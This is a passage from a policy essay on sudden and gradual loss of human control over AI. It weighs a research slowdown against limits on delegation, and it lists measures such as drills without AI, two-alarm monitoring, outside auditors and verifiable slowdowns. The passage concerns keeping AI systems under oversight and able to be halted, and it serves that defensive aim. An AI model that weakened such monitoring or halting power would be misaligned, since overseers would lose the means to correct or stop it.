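A slowdown in AI research could reduce the risk of a sudden loss of control in a lab but make gradual loss more likely elsewhere. IFP wants to speed up the spread of existing AI, or at least slow it as little as possible. If the slowdown sent more computing power into hospitals, offices and ministries, people there could become dependent on AI faster. A limit on delegating work to AI can slow that drift but raise the risk of sudden loss. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and a strict limit might keep that work with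 people who are too slow to stop an attack.

### What helps in both cases

A few measures are useful against either kind of loss:

| Measure | Use in a sudden loss | Use in a gradual loss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills without the AI | People can order a shutdown because they know they can cope with it | Staff find out which skills they are losing | Extra staff, slower work and some worse results |
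| Continuous monitoring with two alarms | An alarm for rapid change goes off within minutes | An alarm fixed to the original level catches slow change | Computing power and false alarms |
| Outsiders with access to records | Someone can press for a halt if the company won't order one | Someone remembers the original standard after staff have left | Fees and the risk of leaked secrets |
| Ways to verify a slowdown | Rivals can stop together | Firms can keep to a shared limit without fear of cheating | Years of research and inspections |

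Drills in working without AI may bring the most benefit for the effort, because the power to halt a system is much less useful if nobody dares to use it. A hospital director who has seen her staff manage for a day without AI can switch it off on a weak warning. Otherwise she will want to be nearly certain that something is wrong first, and a sudden failure won't leave her time for that.

Having outsiders review company records costs relatively little, and the auditors that six companies have promised to hire could start doing it. They would need to keep their own copy of each company's earlier thresholds and check new models against both the old and new versions.

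Whoever holds drills pays for them. A hospital that keeps spare controllers for its pharmacy will look less efficient than one that doesn't, until something goes wrong. Hospitals, like the ten firms that each gain by delegating, would find it easier to keep people in charge if a regulator or insurer required them all to hold the same drills. Aviation authorities already make airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and passengers share the cost through their fares.
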